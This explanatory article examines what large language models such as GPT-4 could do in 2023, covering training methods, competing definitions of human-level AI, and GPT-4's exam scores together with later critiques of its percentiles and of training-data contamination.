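# What large language models could do in 2023, and what it implied about the arrival of human-level AI

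## Language models in 2023 and the meanings of human-level ability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and by learning to predict that text it picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill at tasks that people do in words or code. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model that passed many exams meant for people. Within weeks programmers had built software that let it work in steps, check its answers and call other programs. People drew very different conclusions about how soon AI would match humans across the full range of tasks, partly because they disagreed about the evidence and partly because they disagreed about what "match humans" means.

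### How developers make a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) so that the correct token gets a slightly higher probability next time. This process repeats across the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web.

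Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. Brown and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each token. Two are a multiplication and an addition, and the other four come from the pass backwards through the network to compute the adjustments. Multiplying six operations by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure covers one training run and excludes the experiments that precede it, a convention that the research group Epoch AI also follows.

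A model fresh from this process is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user wants. It may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI adopted. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

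Post-training had a large effect. Contractors preferred the outputs of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the post-trained model's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the plain model was given solved examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found little sign that post-training made the model more intelligent, at least on exams. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after its training with human feedback. The feedback seems mostly to have made it easier for people to use an ability that next-token prediction had already produced.

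### Prompts, solved examples and benchmarks

A prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model. Brown and colleagues tried three kinds on GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as to translate an English word into French. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, usually between 10 and 100. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so they affect its answers only while they are in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

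GPT-3's scores did not always rise with each added example. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, perhaps because it needed several to recognize the pattern. The score with no examples was already eight points above the previous record. Brown and colleagues cited it in reply to Yonatan Bisk and others, who had noted the small gain from a recent doubling of model size and concluded that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward".

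TriviaQA and LAMBADA are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule that let researchers compare models. MMLU, a benchmark cited constantly in 2023, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, both with five solved examples in the prompt. Scores depend on the prompt as well as the model, and published comparisons do not always hold the prompt constant. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Only GPT-4 had prompts that called for written-out reasoning, and it had also seen part of the benchmark's practice material in training. It is therefore hard to tell from the two scores how much of the gap comes from GPT-4 being a better model.

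### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 was mainly a tool for programmers, but in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public free of charge. OpenAI (2022) built it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, using the same post-training steps and a new set of conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT gave plausible-sounding answers that were wrong, and that it could fail a question in one phrasing and get it right in another.

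OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, Guzman (2023) described it that day as an update to the technology behind ChatGPT. It accepted images as well as text. In a blind comparison, raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. OpenAI conceded that, like earlier models, GPT-4 made up facts, could take in only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience.

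OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or details of the training method. Anyone who wanted to extrapolate from GPT-4 therefore first had to guess its most important input, training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67 times GPT-3's, based on what is known of the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. The run was enormous for its time, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site could by then have done 23 such runs in a month.

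GPT-4's main rivals in 2023 were Google's Bard and, in December, its Gemini models; Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2; and Meta's Llama 2. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Gemini model used more than twice GPT-4's training compute.

### What "human-level" can mean

Human-level general ability, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means the ability to match people on nearly all cognitive tasks, though people who use the term often mean different things. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a system that works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most work of economic value. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, wanted human reliability as well as flexibility, and proposed five tests, including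 cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues objected that range is not enough if the answers are unreliable.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which polled 2,778 researchers in late 2023, defines it as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. This is a high bar because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. An older definition of the same term required only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

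Small changes in wording can affect these forecasts a lot. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply. The two events sound much the same, but the combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The survey team cannot fully explain the gap of about 70 years. Respondents may have read the two questions differently, or thinking through particular jobs first may have made the group asked about occupations more cautious.

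Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably be enough. One is that AI can do the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human labor. Open Philanthropy later admitted that most newcomers misunderstood the term, possibly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound routine.

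A system could meet this definition without meeting the others. Suppose an AI reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments so well that technology advances as fast as it did in the industrial revolution, but it cannot negotiate a contract or drive a truck. It would be transformative, but it would not be an AGI in the sense of matching people on nearly all cognitive tasks, and it would fall well short of high-level machine intelligence.

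### Two attempts to make the target measurable

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the single threshold for human-level AI with a grid. One axis is generality, from a narrow set of tasks to a wide range of non-physical ones that includes learning new skills. The other is performance, which they grade against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a system's English prose only with that of fluent, literate writers.

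| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
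| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

A general system is rated at a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code, but weaker mathematics and factual accuracy kept them at Emerging overall. The grid also helps clarify older disagreements about AGI, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's "AGI" sits at level 1, while OpenAI's charter describes something nearer level 4. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, so placing a system on the grid still requires judgment.

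In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined levels of AGI by time. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets a fixed time *t* per task. The system itself has no time limit. A one-second AGI must recognize objects and answer trivia. A one-minute AGI must use common-sense reasoning and answer questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI must handle exams and most white-collar tasks, and a one-day AGI must build a new app or review a scientific paper. A one-month AGI could found a startup or make new scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI could do basically everything.

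Ngo judged the systems of early 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. GPT-4 had just passed many exams, which are on his list of one-hour tasks, but his definition requires a system to handle most tasks of a given length, and exams are only one kind. This suggests how far exam results could mislead. He expected long tasks to be hard because the longer a model works, the further it drifts from anything in its training data, and because training on long tasks takes more compute and more calendar time.

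Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies routes to AGI, objected that tasks of equal length can differ in kind. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new type of lidar might each take a person a month. He thought language models might soon manage the summary but would never manage the lidar design, because it requires developing concepts that aren't on the internet. Ngo agreed that models would not become capable of all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected smaller gaps between them than Byrnes did. The objection also applies to the time horizons that researchers later measured, which likewise grade tasks by how long they take people.

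### Four views on pace

When asked, Ngo guessed that *t* might grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years off. He called the figure a rough ballpark. Others had firmer opinions, four of which recur in the debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, expected human-level ability soon through further scaling and better use of models. He replied to Ngo that nearly everything still out of reach at the end of 2025 would be feasible by the end of 2027. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy thought one could estimate a date by modeling how much compute the necessary training would take and when developers could afford it. Byrnes thought language models would stall short of original research and that going further would require new algorithmic ideas. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects to come slowly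 whatever the models can do, because firms, laws and working habits change slowly.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, run as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

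## GPT-4's scores on exams written for people

The 2023 argument about the pace of AI progress began with exam results that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4. The company reported the model's scores on more than 30 tests, most of them written for people. They included the American bar exam, university entrance tests, Advanced Placement (AP) exams in 15 subjects for high-school students, a biology olympiad, programming contests and theory exams for sommeliers. OpenAI gave the same tests to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Exam scores were appealing evidence because they could be compared directly with people's, and most readers have some idea how hard a bar exam is.

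### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used recent, publicly available official exams or practice exams from 2022 and 2023 study books. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt began with several similar questions that had been solved and explained. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation of the new question and chose a letter. OpenAI obtained most of these exams in pairs. It adjusted its method on one exam and ran the other once for the reported score, so it could not keep changing the prompt to improve that score.

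For written questions, OpenAI used a separate prompt that simply asked GPT-4 to answer, and gave it one attempt at each. One or two outside contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the answers where the quality of the writing counted. OpenAI marked the rest against the official rubrics.

The researchers then combined the two parts using each exam's published rules, or the closest public approximation. On the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, a section score is 130 plus 40 times the share of correct answers. GPT-4 got 82.5% of the quantitative questions right, which gives 163 out of 170. Finally, they looked up that score in the latest published distribution of human results, which put it at about the 80th percentile. Because AP exams have only five grades, many students get the same one, so the percentile is a range.

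### Where GPT-4 did well and badly

| Test | GPT-4 (percentile) | GPT-3.5 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 (about 10th) |
| LSAT, for law school entry | 163 of 180 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 (31st–33rd) |
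| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, school mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12, for older students | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) | 30 (4th–8th) |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

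GPT-4 did best on exams where wide reading and a short chain of inference are enough, such as the verbal part of the GRE and the biology olympiad, and worst on problems whose solutions take many steps that are not apparent from the question. The clearest example is Leetcode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews, because the format stays the same while the problems get harder. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. On Codeforces, it solved no problems in about half of the simulated contests, even with ten attempts at each problem.

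The AMC 10 score of 30 means five right answers out of 25, which is what guessing among five options would produce on average. GPT-4 got ten right on the AMC 12, which covers more advanced material. With only 25 questions, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the percentile a lot, and OpenAI had to estimate both percentiles from the previous year's results.

Essays were the other weak point, although GPT-4 could write good long answers in some subjects. It earned about 95% of the marks on the written part of AP US History and 85% in biology. In English Literature it earned 39% on the essays and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* (Capelouto, 2023) quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, who took the results to show that the model was "incapable of abstract creativity". The two AP English exams and the GRE had only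 eight essays in total, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### MMLU and the effect of post-training

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark, in 2020. It became a standard test because it covers so many fields and a program can grade it. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4's 86.4% also beat the 75.2% of the best earlier system, whose developers had tuned it for such tests. OpenAI had software translate the questions into 26 other languages. In 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 beat earlier language models' best score in English. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 relied on having seen the exact English wording.

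Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model. Scores on individual exams changed more, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% on GRE quantitative and falling from 90.0% to 76.7% on AP Microeconomics, but each of these changes amounts to only four questions.

### The bar exam

The bar exam result drew the most attention. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the test for OpenAI, described it in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). They used the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test that most American states now accept. It has 200 multiple-choice questions worth 200 points, six essays worth 120, and two performance tests worth 80. In a performance test, the candidate uses a case file and a small library of legal sources to write the kind of memo a junior lawyer would write.

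On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, an early version of GPT-3 had scored 34.2% and ChatGPT 49.2%. GPT-4 scored 75.7%, against about 68% for the average human candidate. It beat the average candidate in five of the seven subjects, including contracts, by 18 points, but trailed by six points in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In about 15% of the torts questions, it ranked the correct answer last of the four.

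For the written parts, Katz and colleagues gave the model one sub-question at a time, which produced fuller answers. Two of the team, a law professor and a practicing attorney, agreed on marks by comparing the answers with good answers that state bars had released. On the essays, GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 and ChatGPT averaged 3.0; a 4 usually passes. GPT-4's errors included miscalculating how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and mishandling the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law. The team had expected the performance tests to be harder than the essays, since candidates must reason only from the supplied sources even when these contradict real law. GPT-4 mostly kept to the sources and again averaged 4.2.

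The total came to 297 points, one fewer than OpenAI lists, and pass marks range from 260 to 273 depending on the state. The multiple-choice part contributed 157 points and is the most reliable evidence, because the answers are fixed and a program graded them. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the exam, reported a national mean of 140.7 for July 2026 (NCBE (2026) gives 142.4 for the year before). The essay marks are less reliable, since two of the paper's authors assigned them and knew that a model had written the answers. But the pass does not depend much on lenient marking. Given GPT-4's multiple-choice score, an average of 3.5 on the written parts would have cleared even the highest pass mark. The 90th percentile ranking is less certain, and *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates.

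### The medical licensing exam

American doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps between medical school and independent practice. For *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023), a team from Microsoft and OpenAI, bought official practice material with 2,173 self-assessment questions and 376 sample questions. To get a baseline without clever prompting, they had the models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

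| Material | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Five | 86.7% | 53.6% |
| Self-assessment | None | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| Sample exam | Five | 86.7% | 58.8% |
| Sample exam | None | 84.3% | 56.9% |

A candidate needs roughly 60% to pass, so GPT-3.5 fell just short and GPT-4 passed easily.

About one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image, which the text-only version of GPT-4 could not process. With five solved examples in the prompt, it still got 70% of these questions right on the self-assessment and 80% on the sample exam. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn after late meals and showed a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 correctly inferred the cause from the history alone. But in an exam question like this, the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts, while a doctor has to find them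 by deciding what to ask and what to look at.

Nori and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. At a similar level of confidence, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct. Calibration matters in medicine because users need to know when to distrust an answer. Post-training may worsen it, since OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on part of MMLU and the post-trained model was much less so.

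The medical results also qualify OpenAI's finding that post-training left exam ability unchanged. The base model did about 3 to 5 points better than the released one. On the Step 2 self-assessment, with no solved examples, the base model scored 90.6% and the released model 84.8%. The team did not test the part of the exam closest to a doctor's work, the 13 computer simulations in Step 3 in which candidates manage a patient's care as the case develops.

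GPT-4 also did much better than GPT-3.5 on exams in Polish. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) reports the models' results on exams that Polish doctors take to qualify as specialists. GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297, while a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 passed 222. GPT-4's scores varied a lot by field, with 70% to 82% on the geriatrics exams but only 50% to 55% on those in pediatric dentistry.

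### From exam scores to a forecast

GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, and by that December OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that it could test on the biology olympiad. In less than a year, the best models had gone from failing to passing exams in law and medicine, and from the bottom grade to the second-highest in calculus. OpenAI reported that it "did no specific training for these exams". People who expected human-level AI soon could argue that general training had improved performance in many fields at once, so another generation or two of models would improve it in the rest.

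One forecast of this kind had already succeeded. In December 2022, Katz and Bommarito tested GPT-3.5 on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, and it failed. Judging from the progress between earlier models, they wrote that a model could pass within 18 months. GPT-4 passed in March 2023, as Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* recounts. Katz and Bommarito had correctly predicted improvement and, if anything, underestimated its speed. But they were extrapolating on a single test, from a model already near the pass mark.

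Inferring human-level general ability from these scores requires further assumptions. One is that an exam score indicates the same thing about a model as about a person. Examiners can test a small sample of legal knowledge because a person who has it has usually also learned to read a contract and follow instructions over a long day. A model may have the knowledge without those skills. Another assumption is that the low scores on hard programming problems and contest mathematics would soon rise with more of the same training. If those tasks needed something different, as people who thought new ideas were necessary believed, success on the bar exam was little guide to progress on them.

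Scores also depend on how well the training data covers a field. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tested an open model on the exam for people who run American nuclear reactors. The model scored 51.9% before any adaptation. According to the paper, legal and clinical writing is abundant on the web, while knowledge of reactor operations is found in scarce regulatory and vendor documents. This scarcity plausibly limits what a model can learn from general training, though this one had only 31 billion parameters and a frontier system might have done much better.

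Pass marks and percentiles can also make steady progress look sudden. Human candidates' scores cluster in the middle of the range, so a gain of 85 points out of 400 moved a model from the 10th percentile to the 90th on the bar exam. The gain was also large in raw points, but it would have attracted less notice on a test with no pass mark.

The forecast depended above all on the next jump being as large as GPT-4's and arriving as quickly, which did not happen in the first year. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which combines results from many benchmarks into one index, gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2. Nearly a year later the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. By September 2024 the best model without special training in reasoning had reached 132.7.

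### Later models and harder tests

Progress on the exams picked up again with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them the LSAT from April 2025, which became public only after their training data ended. Five large models answered between 96% and 100% of the 77 questions correctly, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking got every one right. GPT-4 had scored 76% on the multiple-choice questions of its LSAT. When Ku switched off the reasoning phase in the two models that allowed it, accuracy fell by at most eight points, so they still scored well above GPT-4. Two much smaller models, trained to imitate a large model's written reasoning, scored only 53% and 56%, so writing out steps was evidently not enough without a capable underlying model.

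Scores on medical exams had less room to rise. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 95.2% across the three USMLE steps, about three points above GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Gains were larger in specialties where GPT-4 had been weak. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025), accuracy on questions about radiation dose rose from 59.4% with GPT-4 to 87.5% with GPT-5, although GPT-5 still got a quarter of the gynecology questions wrong.

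Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on 200 multiple-choice bar questions. Each answered between 88% and 94% correctly, well above GPT-4's 75.7%. Descrybe was launching a rival product, so it had no reason to inflate their scores. Written law papers remained harder for models. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian law exams, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four multiple-choice exams, but on a written paper about court practice and procedure, all five graders gave the human answers higher marks.

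GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest, but a later model did well on a harder one. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% on the 2025 problems from the AIME, which students take after doing well on the AMC. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped three such benchmarks because the best systems had too little room left to improve. Scores may have been that high partly because test questions had leaked into training data.

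Models soon scored highly even on tests written to be harder. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, designed so that a web search does not reveal the answers. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks* lists scores of about 65% for specialists with doctorates in the relevant field and 34% for experts from other fields. By April 2026 the leading model had reached 91.9%.

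Newer professional tests resemble work more closely, and results on them are again uneven. In October, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking on a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.6%. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, compared ten models on a wider set of tests for the publisher Thomson Reuters. The models scored between 86% and 99% in mathematics, between 67% and 78% in legal reasoning, and no higher than 54% in retrieving legal information.

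## Checks on the exam scores

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, critics were checking its exam results. Some doubted that OpenAI had compared the model with a fair sample of human candidates. Others suspected that its training data had included the questions or close copies of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can learn little about a language model from an exam written for humans, even if the comparison is fair and the questions are new to the model.

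### The comparison group on the bar exam

OpenAI's report gives no source for placing GPT-4 around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, tried to trace the figure. The draft paper that Katz and colleagues released in March 2023 mentioned it only in a footnote, which cited a chart from a recent sitting, the Illinois exam of February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

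Many people who fail in July try again in February, so the February candidates are an unusual group. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The state's pass rate was 68% in July 2022 and 43% the following February. On an Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score of 298 falls to about the 68th percentile.

Repeaters also make up about 23% of July candidates nationally, and on the multiple-choice part they score some 16 points below first-timers. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-timers alone. Their mean score on the multiple-choice part is 143.8 out of 200. The examiners scale the written part to have about the same mean and spread, so he doubled the figure to get a mean total of 287.6. He then assumed that total scores follow a normal curve, and worked out its width from New York's pass mark and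 first-time pass rate. The share of candidates who fail shows how many standard deviations, *z*, separate the pass mark *x* from the mean *μ*, so the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z

Martínez does not print the standard deviation, but his percentile tables imply that it is about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then about 0.30 standard deviations above the mean of 287.6 ((298 − 287.6) / 35), which is roughly the 62nd percentile if scores are normally distributed.

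To compare GPT-4 with people who qualified as lawyers, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. They make up about 31% of the curve. Another 31% scored between 270 and GPT-4's 298, so GPT-4 beat 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48% and its results section gives 45%. The calculation supports 45%, while 48% matches the paper's table entry for a score of 300.

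| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written part, but a candidate can pass with weak essays and a strong multiple-choice score.

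Katz and his co-author Michael Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point addresses the repeaters. The main text of their final paper compares GPT-4's score with the pass marks and gives no overall percentile. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the study for *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson pointed to an appendix of the technical report, where the relevant line says that outside collaborators ran the exam.

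### The bar exam score itself

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost the same as the 75.7% Katz and colleagues had found. The wording of the prompt mattered more than he first expected, since their two prompts had done equally well. GPT-4 got 70.9% when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included solved bar questions. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

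The essay marks are much less reliable. Official graders work from a detailed point sheet for each question, and before they start they blindly mark 30 practice essays until their scores agree. Katz and colleagues used no such sheet and instead compared GPT-4's essays with "good" answers from Maryland, whose marks are known only to the state's board. They say they could not replicate the official process but tried to mark conservatively, and that other colleagues who saw samples gave marks at least as high. If their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's written part would drop to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates, but GPT-4 would still pass in most states.

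### Questions in the training data

If an exam question was in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the answer. To check for this contamination, OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three 50-character stretches at random, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. It then recalculated the exam score without the flagged questions.

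This check flagged none of the bar exam and 39% of the LSAT. Leaving out the flagged questions raised GPT-4's LSAT score from 163 to 169 and lowered its SAT math score, where 7% of questions were flagged, from 710 to 700. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on most exams. That is a fair conclusion about copied text, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 may have seen some of the unflagged questions in different wording. The check would miss a question that someone had posted with the names and numbers changed.

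Narayanan and Kapoor also had evidence that GPT-4 had memorized programming problems. Horace He, a software engineer, had tried it on easy problems from the contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so they tested problems from around that date. The model regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and solved none published after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title and no internet access.

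OpenAI's published Codeforces rating for GPT-4, which was very low, is unaffected because the company used recent problems. It is therefore the better guide to how the model handled programming problems it had not seen.

Splitting by date gives a milder result on the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 0.338 out of 1 on the 2023 paper, which it could not have seen, and 0.396 on the older ones. The model wrote out its reasoning and answered each question several times, and the most common answer was used. Some of the older papers were also easier, so memorization may have raised the older scores by even less than that gap suggests.

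### Exams that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen

The medical licensing results are harder to explain by memorization, because Nori and colleagues bought the questions from behind a paywall. The team also built a probe that prompts a model to reproduce a test question and measures how closely the output matches the original. On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4 reproduced questions with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On the medical questions, the overlap never reached 50%. A match is good evidence of memorization, but the team acknowledges that the absence of a match does not show that the text was missing from the training data. Together, the paywall and the probe results make it unlikely that recall explains GPT-4's lead of about 30 points over GPT-3.5.

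The Polish specialist exams are a less clear case. They went online in April 2023, and the version of GPT-4 that passed 222 of them had training data up to December of that year. Pokrywka and colleagues thought the model was unlikely to have learned the answers, because the answer keys were in separate compressed files that listed only question numbers and letters. But doctors may have discussed the questions online.

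A teacher can avoid most of these problems by writing a new exam. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the economist Bryan Caplan used the midterm from a course he had never taught, so GPT-4 could not have learned from earlier versions. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and 50 was enough for an A. One question asked how large a population must be before strict measures against a pandemic do more harm than good, if they save 800,000 years of life but reduce everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. GPT-4 divided 800,000 by 0.01 and correctly answered 80 million.

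It did worst on the question of whether an effective altruist (someone who tries to do the most good per dollar) should fund a universal basic income. Caplan gave it 10 out of 15, partly because it missed his view that an experiment would help show believers that the policy is a mistake. Readers complained that he took off marks for disagreeing with his politics. He was the only grader and knew whose answers he was marking, which could have pushed the score either way. The exam was new, but another question was about an essay Caplan had already published.

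### Rewritten benchmark questions

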